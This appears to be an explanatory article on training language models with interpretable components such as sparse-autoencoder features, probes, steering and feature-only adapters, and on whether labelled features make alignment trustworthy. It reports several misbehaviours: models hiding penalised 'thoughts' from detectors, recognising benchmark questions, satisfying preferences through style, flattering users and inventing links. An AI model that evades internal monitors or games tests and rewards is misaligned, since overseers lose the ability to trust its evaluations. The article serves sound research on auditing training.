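# Does training AI with interpretable components make its alignment more trustworthy?

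## What it means to train with labelled features

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. A long first stage of training adjusts the weights until the model predicts ordinary text well. Later stages, called post-training, adjust them again so that the model answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Nobody sets the weights by hand or can read rules off them.

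Interpretability research tries to work out what the numbers inside an AI model represent. Most of its tools inspect a model after training. Some researchers now use the same tools during training, so that patterns labelled "honesty" or "flattery", for example, influence what the model learns. Whether this makes the resulting model easier to trust depends largely on what each pattern is and how it was labelled.

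### From internal activity to features

When a model processes a passage, every token passes through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents the token as a vector $\mathbf{h}$ of $D$ numbers, called activations. A single activation seldom means anything on its own. Most work in the area starts from the hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions in this $D$-dimensional space, so that a passage about bridges moves the vector along one direction and a passage full of flattery moves it along another. According to a second hypothesis, superposition, a model represents more than $D$ concepts by using directions that are almost at right angles to each other. A feature is one such direction, or sometimes a single neuron, that researchers take to represent one concept.

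The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites the model's activity as a few active features out of many thousands. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the company Anthropic. An SAE has two halves. The encoder computes how strongly each feature $i$ is active:

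$$f_i(\mathbf{h}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}^{\text{enc}}_i \cdot \mathbf{h} + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right)$$

It multiplies the vector by a set of learned weights, adds a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero (the job of the ReLU function). The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from the $F$ features:

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{w}^{\text{dec}}_i$$

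Each $\mathbf{w}^{\text{dec}}_i$ is a direction in the model's activity, and the rebuilt vector is a sum of these directions, each in proportion to how active its feature is. Training the SAE means minimising a loss with two terms, averaged over many tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|\mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} f_i(\mathbf{h})\,\|\mathbf{w}^{\text{dec}}_i\|_2\right]$$

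The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every active feature, which pushes most activations to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty includes the factor $\|\mathbf{w}^{\text{dec}}_i\|_2$, the length of the feature's direction, because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions very long.

This loss doesn't measure whether features match concepts or whether people can understand them. Researchers are betting that a sparse description will also be readable, and to a fair degree it is. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained had roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. For 82 per cent of the features in the smallest SAE, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so the method found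 features that inspecting neurons one by one would have missed. The reconstructions left up to 35 per cent of the variance in the activity unexplained, and the SAEs covered only one layer in the middle of the model.

### How a feature gets its label

An SAE represents features as numbered directions without names. To name a feature, a researcher runs a large body of text through the model, collects the passages on which the feature fires most strongly, and writes a short description of what they have in common. Templeton and colleagues used the top 20 passages. For feature 31164353 in their largest SAE, nearly all of these mention the Golden Gate Bridge, so the feature is easy to label.

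Nobody can do this by hand for 34 million features, so a language model usually does it. In one version, the model writes an explanation of a feature, then uses only that explanation to predict how strongly the feature will fire on new passages. In another, it rates how well a description fits each passage, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (cleanly identifies the text). In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini, a small commercial model, randomly sampled examples and asked for a description. They had it label clusters of features because large SAEs tend to split one recognisable behaviour into many narrow features.

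A label made this way starts as a guess about when the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues therefore check whether the concept is reliably present when the feature is active, and whether changing the feature changes the model's output as the label predicts. They found it harder to measure whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present. This matters for safety because a "deception" feature that stays inactive during half of all deceptions would be unreliable for detecting deception.

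A labelled feature consists of a variable that the model computes with and a description for people. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) separates these two parts in its definition of a concept. The example from here on is a feature labelled "honesty", which pairs a direction in the model's activity with one English word. Its real counterpart is feature 560566 in the smallest of the Claude SAEs, which has the description "openness and honesty".

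### Probes and steering

An SAE looks for features with no particular concept in mind. A probe begins with the concept. To build one for honesty, researchers collect answers that they already know to be honest or dishonest, record the model's activity on each, and fit a small classifier. In its simplest form it computes

$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h} + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, so that $p$ reads as the probability that the answer is honest. An accurate probe shows that information about honesty is present in the activity. It does not show that the model uses the information when it writes, and Madsen and colleagues point to studies in which probes scored well even on randomised representations. A stronger conclusion is available, as Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, note, when changing the activity that the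 probe reads also changes the model's behaviour in a systematic way.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, describes a simpler way to find a direction for a personality trait. The model receives one set of instructions to display the trait and another to suppress it. The direction is the model's average activity under the first set minus its average activity under the second.

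Steering uses a direction to change what the model writes. At every token, the researcher replaces $\mathbf{h}$ with

$$\mathbf{h} + \alpha \mathbf{v},$$

where $\mathbf{v}$ is the direction and $\alpha$ the strength of the push. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. The amount makes a large difference: in Lambert's illustration, a model under a push towards "evil" gives slightly less ethical advice at $\alpha = 0.5$ and extreme, harmful content at $\alpha = 2.5$.

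Templeton and colleagues used a closely related method, which fixes a feature at a chosen value, on the "openness and honesty" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. They asked the model to forget a word, which a network of this kind cannot do, and by default it replied that it had. When they turned the feature up, it answered accurately instead. This is decent evidence that the feature is related to honest answers, though it comes from one prompt. The researchers caution against concluding much from the existence of such features, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

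### Where a feature can enter training

Much of post-training is preference training. Each example consists of a prompt and two answers, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. Developers either train a separate reward model to predict these judgements and then use reinforcement learning to raise the score of the main model's answers, or they adjust the main model on the pairs directly. In both cases the ideal end point has the same form, which Bhalla and colleagues take as their starting point:

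$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

For a prompt $x$, the trained model $\pi^{*}$ assigns each answer $y$ its probability before training, $\pi_0$, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward $r$. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the trained model can move from the original.

The reward $r$ is a single number, so it combines different properties of an answer. If the preferred answers in a dataset are more honest than the rejected ones, but also longer and with more bullet points, the reward rises with all of these properties and training strengthens them all. An interpretable component, meaning any labelled feature, probe or concept layer inside a training procedure, offers a way to treat them separately. It can be used at several points in the procedure.

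Labelled features can first enter training through the data. A developer can measure the honesty feature on both answers in every pair and discard the pairs in which the less honest answer was preferred. Features can also guide which examples to keep. In *Follow the Features*, Swift and Psounis (2026) ranked SAE features by how strongly and steadily they fire across a dataset, then trained models on just the 100 examples that best express the top five. For Qwen 3 8B, this subset gave a combined score of 20.51, compared with 18.92 for the full dataset and 22.61 for GRAPE, a selection method that does not use SAE features. For Llama 3.1 8B, their method beat GRAPE, but every score was below 2. The SAE came from a third model, Gemma 3 12B, so its features describe how Gemma represents the data and only indirectly what Qwen or Llama learned. Swift and Psounis also selected examples using only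 feature numbers, not labels, so the method did not depend on anyone's interpretation of the features.

A second entry point is the reward. The developer scores each answer with the honesty feature or an honesty probe, and adds the score $s$ with some weight $\lambda$:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

The same formula with a minus sign discourages an unwanted concept such as flattery. Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire built rewards of this kind from probes that grade a model's corrections of its own doubtful claims. In the essay *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind distinguishes this from a more direct variant, which puts the score into the training loss itself. The optimiser can then calculate exactly how to alter the internal activity to change the score, whereas with a reward it must rely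 on trial and error.

Developers can also try to reduce how much a model learns an unwanted behaviour by steering its internal activity towards that behaviour during training. For example, if the dataset contains many flattering, dishonest answers that annotators liked, the developer steers the model away from honesty. The steering already makes those answers likely, so the weights need to change less to fit them, and less dishonesty should remain when the developer removes the steering at the end. Bhalla and colleagues call this "explaining away" a concept. They get a similar effect with a prompt that explicitly asks for the unwanted behaviour during training and is removed afterwards.

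They compared these methods on Llama 3.1 8B, after rewriting 5 per cent of the training data to teach it unwanted traits, including overconfidence and a habit of bringing up goblins. Steering, reward correction and prompting all reduced the traits substantially, though the amount varied by trait. Deleting the tokens that expressed a trait from the data was less reliable for traits like overconfidence that are not confined to particular words.

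All of these methods use the labelled feature only during training. The finished model has ordinary weights and no part labelled "honesty", so any explanation of its honesty is an account of how it was trained.

A concept layer is different because it stays. Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, built one into Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The layer sits between the main body of the network and its output, and it splits the score $\ell_y$ of every candidate token $y$ into a sum:

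$$\ell_y = \sum_{c} \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

Here $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is the remainder that no concept accounts for. If "honesty" were one of the concepts, a user could read off how much it added to the score of the word "no" in a given answer, and could delete that contribution knowing in advance exactly how the score would change.

This design also starts with the labels, whereas an SAE's features are labelled after they are learned. The team had a language model tag 44 million chunks of text, merged the tags into a library of more than 33,000 concepts, and then trained Steerling-8B so that each concept variable matched its annotations. This makes the labels better grounded than guesses made afterwards. But there can still be leakage, where a variable carries information its label doesn't cover. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports"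 variable that also encodes gender.

In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) froze an existing model and its SAE and trained only a small adapter, which reads the model's activity at one layer and turns SAE features up or down. Preference training can therefore change the model's behaviour only through labelled features.

### Two claims in one word

Suppose a developer adds the honesty score to the reward, and the model then makes fewer false statements on a test. Calling the model "more trustworthy" could mean that it behaves better, which the test supports for the kind of situation it covers. It could also mean that we have good grounds for believing the model gives true answers because the feature labelled "honesty" now controls what it writes.

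The test result gives little support to the second claim, because other explanations fit it as well. The feature may also fire on cautious phrasing, and the model may have learned to hedge, which leaves fewer statements that could be false. Or it may have learned to recognise questions that look like a test. These explanations imply different behaviour outside the test, for instance when a user insists on a plain yes or no. Nanda's essay gives this as a reason to work with internals, since they might reveal whether a model acted for the right reasons or only because it was being watched.

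Madsen and colleagues divide the second claim further. An explanation is causally faithful if the variable it names has the stated effect on the output, and semantically faithful if the words describe what the variable encodes. Our honesty feature could pass only the first test if turning it up reliably changed the answers but "honesty" was the wrong word for what it encodes.

The adapter experiment shows, in a real model, that one of the two claims can be true without the other. Ferrao and colleagues trained their adapter on preference pairs for Gemma-2-9B-it, an open model from Google, and its score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, rose from 61.02 to 62.08. The adapter cut the share of active features with labels about ethics, safety and honesty by about 54 per cent, and raised the share with labels about style and formatting by about 256 per cent. When the researchers switched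 off its changes to the style features, the preference loss rose from 2.46 to 3.21. Switching off its changes to the ethics and honesty group raised the loss only to 2.67, although that group was larger. A reader who knew only that training had worked through labelled features might well have expected honesty features to be responsible.

The one-point gain on TruthfulQA is small, and the same adapter took the model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 75.73 to zero, so the model was "better behaved" only on that one measure. The switching-off experiment tracked the preference loss and not TruthfulQA, so it doesn't show what produced the extra point. The sorting of features into "style" and "honesty" also relied on their labels. Still, looking at labelled features showed the researchers that the obvious explanation was wrong.

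People draw at least four conclusions from results like these. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* argues that labelled parts make training auditable, because developers can see what each example would teach a model and choose which lessons to keep. A more sceptical view is that labels are only plausible stories, since a language model can write a fluent description even for a group of texts that have nothing in common. A third view is that only tested behaviour justifies trust, whatever explanation of the model's internals accompanies it. The fourth, which *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* raises as a worry about Goodfire's plans, is that training on a feature makes the feature unreliable as evidence, because a model penalised for "bad thoughts" may learn to have them where the detector can't find them.

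## The case that labelled features show what training teaches

The argument that labelled parts make training auditable starts with a criticism of how developers train models now. They assemble a dataset, train the model, test it, change the dataset in a way they hope will help, and train again. In Goodfire's February 2026 essay, Thomas McGrath compares this to an open-loop controller, which issues commands without measuring their effect along the way. Developers don't see what an individual example changes in the model, and the final tests catch only the faults someone thought to look for.

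In McGrath's alternative, which he calls intentional design, developers use interpretability tools to inspect what a model would learn from each training example and select among those lessons. He expects this to produce better behaviour. He also expects developers to know where the behaviour came from, because they would have watched training strengthen some features and leave others unchanged.

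### Reading the lessons in one example

McGrath illustrates the idea with a text in which a model does basic maths while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts improves the model's maths and also makes it talk like a pirate all the time. To see both lessons in advance, he takes the gradient $\mathbf{g}_t$, which measures how the training loss would respond to a small change in the model's activity at token $t$, and compares it with the direction of every SAE feature:

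$$a_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_i(\mathbf{h}_t)\,\big(\mathbf{w}^{\text{dec}}_i \cdot \mathbf{g}_t\big)$$

A feature has a large score $a_i$, positive or negative, if it is active in the text and moving along its direction would change the loss. In this example, training strengthens useful features, but also "encouraging and positive language" and "transitional phrases beginning with So", which happen to occur in the text.

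Because the features have labels, a person can respond to this list in ordinary words. Someone who writes "I wish you would stop talking like a pirate" has identified some of the features, and a suitable algorithm could then leave out the changes to those features. An ordinary preference label carries far less information because it only marks one answer as better than another. McGrath imagines that a language model with a written constitution could eventually read the list for every training example and decide what to keep.

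McGrath says that the obvious algorithm, deleting the pirate directions from the gradient, fails. The data still reward pirate speech, so the model learns another way to produce it. He concludes that a workable method should change what the model needs to learn, for example by steering it towards the trait during training, rather than work against gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Goodfire's reward for reducing hallucinations, which takes its score from a frozen copy of the model, follows the same principle.

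The case is strongest for faults nobody expects. McGrath cites work by Owain Evans's group on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow task makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. Developers have to imagine such a side effect before they can test for it, but they can find it in a list of affected features just by noticing an entry that doesn't belong.

However, the list can contain only what the features represent. SAEs leave part of a model's activity unexplained, and anything the model learns there wouldn't appear on the list. McGrath admits that a feature's meaning can also drift as training changes the model around it, and that current methods mostly shape fairly simple behaviours. He also thinks that much of a network's structure doesn't consist of separate straight directions. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, he and his colleague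 Dan Balsam describe moving from SAEs towards studying geometric structure.

McGrath proposes judging interpretability tools by whether they make training produce the desired results. This is a sensible test of control, but a tool that mislabels features could pass it. If the "pirate" feature actually represents informal speech in general, removing its influence would still get rid of the pirate talk, but the developer would misunderstand what had changed.

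### Splitting the reward into concepts

*Anatomy of Post-Training*, which Bhalla and colleagues published in June 2026 with McGrath among the authors, turns the idea into a mathematical model and tries it on a real dataset. The model begins with the usual aim of preference training. For a prompt $x$, the developer wants a new policy $\pi$ (a probability for every possible answer $y$) that earns a high reward without moving far from the old policy $\pi_0$. The quantity to maximise is

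$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The second term, the KL divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the new policy's answers, and it grows as the two policies move apart. Since both terms are averages over the same answers, they combine into one:

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}\right]$$

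The denominator is the old policy reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Dividing it by its total over all answers, $Z(x)$, gives a probability distribution $\pi^*$. The expression then equals $-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ plus a constant, $\beta\log Z(x)$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

Suppose a model gives two answers equally often and the reward for the first is higher by 1. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives the first answer $e \approx 2.7$ times as often as the second, or 73 per cent of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, it gives the first answer $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as often, or 88 per cent of the time.

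Next, Bhalla and colleagues divide the reward into concepts. They suppose that it combines the scores $c_i(x,y)$ of many classifiers, each of which measures how far an answer expresses one concept, such as honesty or heavy formatting:

$$\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right) = \prod_i c_i(x,y)^{1/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi^*(y\mid x) = \log\pi_0(y\mid x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i \log c_i(x,y) + K(x)$$

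Here $K(x)$ is the same for every answer and can be ignored. Each concept now has its own term, so a developer who doesn't want the model to learn formatting can subtract the formatting term and leave the others alone. Bhalla and colleagues state that this step requires the concepts to be statistically independent. That independence isn't guaranteed in human preferences, and assuming it causes most of the difficulties in their later experiments.

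### Four ways to remove a concept

In this model, four techniques that researchers had developed separately all remove one term from the sum. Let $u$ be the unwanted concept.

Reward correction is the most direct method. The developer uses a probe or an SAE feature to compute a score $s_u$ that estimates $\log c_u$, then subtracts this score, weighted by $\lambda$, from the reward. If the estimate is exact and $\lambda$ is 1, this removes the term for $u$ from the reward.

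Steering provides the score in another way. The developer steers the old model towards $u$ and measures how much more likely each answer becomes:

$$A_u(x,y) = \log\pi_0^{\text{steered}}(y\mid x) - \log\pi_0(y\mid x)$$

An answer full of formatting becomes much more likely when the model is already leaning towards formatting, so its $A_u$ is high. In the third technique, a prompt that asks for $u$ replaces the steering, and the calculation is otherwise identical. For training on preference pairs, either score enters the loss as follows:

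$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta_\theta + \lambda\,\Delta A_u\big)$$

The term $\Delta_\theta$ measures how far training has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and $\Delta A_u$ is the difference in $A_u$ between the two answers. At the start of training, $\Delta_\theta$ is zero, so the strength of the push on the weights without the correction is $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. If the preferred answer expresses $u$ much more than the rejected one, so that $\lambda\Delta A_u = 2$, the correction reduces the push to $\sigma(-2) \approx 0.12$. The unwanted concept already accounts for most of the preference, so the model has less left to learn from the pair.

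Data filtering, the fourth technique, removes the pairs or words in which $u$ explains the preference, so the reward never includes a term for $u$.

The experiment with traits planted in 5 per cent of the data was a first test of all four. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote about 87,000 example answers and wrote 13,680 new preference pairs, each with a preferred answer that displayed the trait and a neutral rejected one. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to sound overconfident called polar bears "without question the most perfectly adapted mammals" for Arctic cold. With reward correction, it just described their fur and blubber. In the goblin experiment, half the answers to a set of benchmark questions mentioned goblins before the researchers intervened.

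The corrections mostly worked, though this was an easy test. The preferred and rejected answers differed mainly in the planted trait, so the trait was nearly independent of everything else. The researchers also knew what to look for, and they built their detectors from further examples generated by GPT-4.1-mini. On held-out prompts, the detectors were very accurate, with F1 scores (which combine missed cases and false alarms) between 0.96 and 1.00.

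However, directions that detected a trait accurately didn't always control it. The direction for conflict avoidance had an F1 score of 0.97, but when the researchers used it to steer the model, the best result was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 2. The direction for overconfidence detected its trait equally well and scored 1.58. A label can therefore be accurate about when a direction is active but not about what the direction does.

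### Finding out what a dataset will teach

In practice, developers don't know which traits their data contain. Bhalla and colleagues studied this problem using Dolci, a collection of training data that includes 259,922 preference pairs. Ai2, the research institute that created Dolci, trained its Olmo 3 models on it and has published the data, the intermediate versions of the models and the training recipes, so outsiders can check a prediction about the data by running the training themselves.

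Their main method has several steps. They run an SAE over both answers in every pair and record how often each feature fires. They group features that tend to fire together, which gives 814 clusters. They then sort the pairs into 512 groups by topic, using the combined activity of the two answers and ignoring which answer was preferred. If they had used the preferences here, they would have built the result into the groups. For each pair $i$ and feature cluster $m$, they calculate $u_{i,m}$, which is positive when more of the cluster's features are active in the preferred answer than in the rejected one. Finally they compare each group $B_k$ with the rest of the data:

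$$\Delta_{k,m} = \operatorname{mean}_{\,\text{inside } B_k}(u_m) \;-\; \operatorname{mean}_{\,\text{outside } B_k}(u_m)$$

The comparison with the rest matters because preferred answers may simply be longer, and longer answers activate more features of every kind. The researchers also discard any result that changes sign between two halves of the data.

Each large value of $\Delta$ is a prediction, for instance that training will strengthen a certain way of writing on religious topics. To check the predictions, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci and compared the features in its answers before and after. The predicted changes accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the actual changes ($R^2 = 0.9$). A second method, which looks for effects specific to one kind of prompt, reached 0.58. Many of the prompt groups in that method each make up about 0.1 per cent of the data, or some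 260 pairs.

An $R^2$ of 0.9 is impressive, and it supports Goodfire's claim that developers can see much of what a dataset will change before they train on it. But it is stronger evidence for the features than for their labels. The same SAE measured both the prediction and the outcome, and the calculation didn't use the labels, so $R^2$ would still be 0.9 if every label were wrong.

The labels led the researchers to behaviour they could check by other means. One set of features suggested that Dolci rewards answers that comply with unsafe requests. On standard benchmarks of harmful requests, models from several families refused less often after preference training. They also refused fewer harmless requests, so part of the change was a general fall in refusals, which the description "complies with unsafe requests" only partly covers.

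Ai2 wrote in September 2026 that the team had also traced part of the problem to individual pairs in which the preferred answer encouraged compliance and the rejected one discouraged it. The team also found a group of fan-fiction prompts about characters who relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish. Preference training made Olmo more willing to write such stories. Safety teams already test for harmful requests, but probably nobody would write a test for this. The example is trivial, but the same search could find more serious faults.

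The prompt-specific method pointed to other faults, including flattery in answers to physics questions, links to invented web pages on sensitive subjects, and a growing ability to recognise which benchmark a question came from. The last fault makes test scores harder for developers to rely on.

### Removing what the audit found

Knowing about an unwanted lesson is useful even if nobody can remove it, but intentional design is meant to make removal possible too. The results for refusals are fairly good. In Bhalla and colleagues' tests on four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, reward correction was the only method that fairly consistently raised refusals of harmful requests without also raising refusals of harmless ones. It kept much of the general improvement from preference training, and a larger $\lambda$ gave more refusals. Reward correction can also teach more caution than the data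 contain, which isn't possible by deleting data, since that can only prevent a lesson.

The other methods did worse, although all four are mathematically versions of one operation. Prompting gave no consistent improvement, and the researchers dropped it from this experiment. Steering the model towards refusal on the preferred answers also worked poorly, and the refusal direction had less effect on the model after training. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that the model learned to bypass the steering because the data favoured compliance. They got better results by steering on the rejected answers, where the model was learning not to refuse. This fits McGrath's advice about gradient descent, and it means a developer can choose the right feature and still apply it in a way that fails.

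Overlapping concepts cause a different problem, which a small example makes clear. Let $h$ be an answer's score for honesty and $f$ its score for formatting, and suppose that the reward is

$$r = h + f.$$

The developer wants to keep $h$ and remove $f$. The only tool available is a probe labelled "style", and because well-formatted answers in its training examples were often honest too, its score contains half of honesty:

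$$s = f + \tfrac{1}{2}h$$

Subtracting the style score in full gives

$$r' = h + f - \left(f + \tfrac{1}{2}h\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}h.$$

The correction removes the reward for formatting but also halves the reward for honesty. If an honest answer scores $h = 2$ and an equally likely dishonest one scores 0, then with $\beta = 1$ the best policy under the original reward gives the dishonest answer 12 per cent of the time. The correction raises this to 27 per cent. A developer who checked only the formatting would conclude that the correction had worked completely.

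A different weight doesn't solve this. For any $\lambda$, the corrected reward is

$$r' = \left(1-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)h + (1-\lambda)f,$$

so removing all the formatting always costs half the honesty. The developer would have to know about the overlap and take the honesty out of the style score first. Bhalla and colleagues suggest corrections of this kind as future work. The label "style" gives no hint that one is necessary, even though it describes most of what the probe measures.

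The researchers had the same difficulty with real data. They tried to reduce one kind of formatting at a time (bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal rules or em-dashes) and counted each kind in the model's answers with a text search. Reward correction and the deletion of individual words brought formatting down to earlier levels with little loss of general ability. But all the methods also strongly affected the kinds they weren't aimed at. Simple probes trained to detect a single kind acted more like general style detectors. SAE features were more precise, probably because an SAE splits "style" into many narrow features. For the same reason they removed less overall, since a feature for bold text in one setting may miss bold text in another.

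The side effect was harmless here, because a developer who wants less bold text probably won't mind losing the emojis too. Nobody measured whether any of the corrections also made the model less honest.

Narrow faults, such as physics flattery and the pond stories, occur only with a particular kind of prompt, and they were even harder to correct. The researchers used the best available method for each of four such faults. All four became less common on average, but the change was statistically significant only for the invented links. Questionable fan fiction still increased during training after they deleted the matching preference pairs. They then found considerably more of these texts in the data from an earlier training stage, so auditing the preference data alone had identified a real cause but missed what may have been a bigger one.

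Penalizing flattery in general had little effect. The model was already flattering before preference training, and a heavier penalty only returned it to that level. Beyond a certain point, increasing the penalty reduced the model's general ability without further reducing flattery. By contrast, rewarding playfulness made the model steadily more playful, but its ability fell roughly in proportion. This evidence suggests that developers can use labelled features to shape a broad trait that appears clearly in the data, but have much less control over a trait that is rare in the data or already well established in the model.

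### An adapter that can act only through features

In the work on Dolci, the trained model has ordinary weights, and the features are used to predict and correct its training. FSRL (Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning), the method in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, allows a stronger claim because every change made by training passes through labelled features. Ferrao and colleagues describe it as a diagnostic tool, not a rival to normal training.

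Their adapter reads the model's activity $\mathbf{h}$ at one layer and calculates an adjustment for every SAE feature:

$$v_i = \operatorname{sign}(z_i)\,\max(|z_i| - \tau_i,\, 0), \qquad \mathbf{z} = W\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}$$

If $z_i$ is smaller than the threshold $\tau_i$ in either direction, the feature stays as it is. Otherwise the adapter turns it up or down. The new activity is

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \operatorname{Dec}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{v})\big) - \operatorname{Dec}(\mathbf{f}),$$

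where $\mathbf{f}$ contains the original feature values and $\operatorname{Dec}$ is the SAE's decoder. Anything that the SAE failed to capture in $\mathbf{h}$ passes through unchanged. A penalty on $\mathbf{v}$ keeps the number of adjustments small, so that in the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 the adapter adjusts an average of 58 features per token out of about 16,000. The labels cover what the adapter changes. They don't cover how it decides, because it makes that decision from the raw activity.

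Ferrao and colleagues trained adapters for two sizes of Gemma 2 on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and ran the switching-off experiment on both. The table gives the preference loss in each case. The honesty and ethics group, which they call "alignment" features, also covers safety, flattery, violence and several related subjects.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with the full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
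| Honesty and ethics group off | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style group off | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both groups off | 5.45 | 4.10 |
| Features in honesty and ethics group | 11,143 | 2,920 |
| Features in style group | 15,391 | 1,889 |

The rise in loss per feature, which is each group's rise divided by its number of features, is about 37 times as large for style features as for honesty and ethics features in the 2B model. In the 9B model it is 5.5 times as large, which Ferrao and colleagues round to nearly 6. They call this pattern "style-hacking" because the adapter satisfied the preference data mainly by changing how answers looked.

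Ordinary training wouldn't have revealed this. When the researchers trained all the weights of the 2B model on the same data, the loss fell to 2.19, and they got a new set of weights and some test scores. Someone who already suspected formatting could have counted the bullet points in the model's answers, but that wouldn't show how much of the improvement in loss depended on style and how much on honesty. With the adapter, the researchers could switch off each group and measure the difference. The result went against what most people would want from preference training.

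They also used the finding to train new adapters that couldn't change the style features. In the 2B model, the score for truthful answering rose from 56.10 with the first adapter to 60.13 with the new one. In the 9B model it rose from 62.08 to 62.80, which is too small a gain to mean much given that the margin of error on the 2B scores is about 1.7 points.

In this second experiment, without the style features, the 2B adapter only got its loss down to 3.90, compared with 2.58 before, so it seems to have needed them. The 9B adapter reached 2.62, almost as low as the original 2.46, even though it had relied on style features when they were available. For the 9B model, then, the switching-off experiment shows which features the adapter used, but gives little indication of what it would do if a developer made them unavailable.

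### How far the adapter's result reaches

Language models divided the features into the two groups, and a researcher checked only a sample of the results. One model wrote a description of each feature, without a score for the description's quality, and a second, DeepSeek V3, sorted the descriptions. The researcher sorted 300 descriptions by hand for each group and model size. Agreement between the researcher and DeepSeek V3 ranged from 0.448 to 0.764, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For style features in the larger 9B model, it was 0.461. DeepSeek V3 found only 23 of the 67 style features the researcher identified in that sample, so the "style group" probably leaves out most of that model's style features.

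Ferrao and colleagues tested whether sorting errors could explain their result. They assumed that every feature wrongly included in a group had no effect, which raises the average effect of the remaining features, especially in the honesty and ethics group. The ratio fell from 37 to about 22 in the 2B model and from 4.83 to 3.1 in the 9B model. The 4.83 comes from their appendix, whereas the losses in the table would give about 3.6. Style features still have the larger average effect in both models, but the test doesn't account for features that the sorting missed.

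Even with perfect labels, the separate effects of the two groups don't sum to their combined effect. In the 9B model, switching off the honesty and ethics group raises the loss by 0.21, and switching off the style group raises it by 0.75, a total of 0.96. Switching off both at once raises it by 1.64, and the extra 0.68 can't be attributed to either group alone. Each group can probably compensate in part for the other's absence, so removing only one understates its importance.

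This affects the comparison between the two groups. The honesty and ethics group accounts for 0.21 with the style features on, but $4.10 - 3.21 = 0.89$ with them off. The style group's share also rises, from 0.75 to 1.43. Averaging the two orders gives 0.55 for honesty and ethics and 1.09 for style, and the ratio per feature drops from 5.5 to about 3. Style still matters more, but "nearly 6 times" depends on which group the researchers switched off first. The conclusion is much safer for the 2B model, where switching off both groups has an effect of 2.87, compared with 2.59 for the separate effects added together.

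The labels also don't seem to describe what the features do when the adapter amplifies them. In the 2B model, the same features were among the most strongly amplified for questions about Broadway actors, the names of US states and music from the 1920s. One of these features is labelled as legal terminology and another as mathematical notation. The answers had missing spaces, misplaced symbols and fragments of other languages, but no legal language or equations. Ferrao and colleagues interpret this as a general "formatting mask" that the adapter applies regardless of the question. That may be right, but they inferred it from the model's answers, and the labels alone would have suggested something else.

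The broken answers seriously weaken the wider claim that the adapter is a transparent substitute for normal preference training. On a standard comparison of answer quality, the original 9B model won 34.71 per cent of the time, compared with 0.20 per cent with the adapter and 5.57 per cent with an adapter that couldn't use style features. The first adapter also reduced the 9B model's mathematics score to zero. Ferrao and colleagues suggest that features useful for satisfying the preferences are entangled with those needed for reasoning. They also note that their training method has no KL penalty, so nothing keeps the adapted model close to the original.

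A publicly available version of the 9B model, made by training all its weights with the same method, scored 77.78 in mathematics, slightly above the original's 75.73. Its preference loss was 2.74, higher than the adapter's 2.46. The adapter fitted the preferences better than normal training did but produced a far worse model, so it is unlikely that the two kinds of training taught the same thing. Their results were more alike for the 2B model, where normal training also cut the mathematics score sharply, from 53.45 to 4.40.

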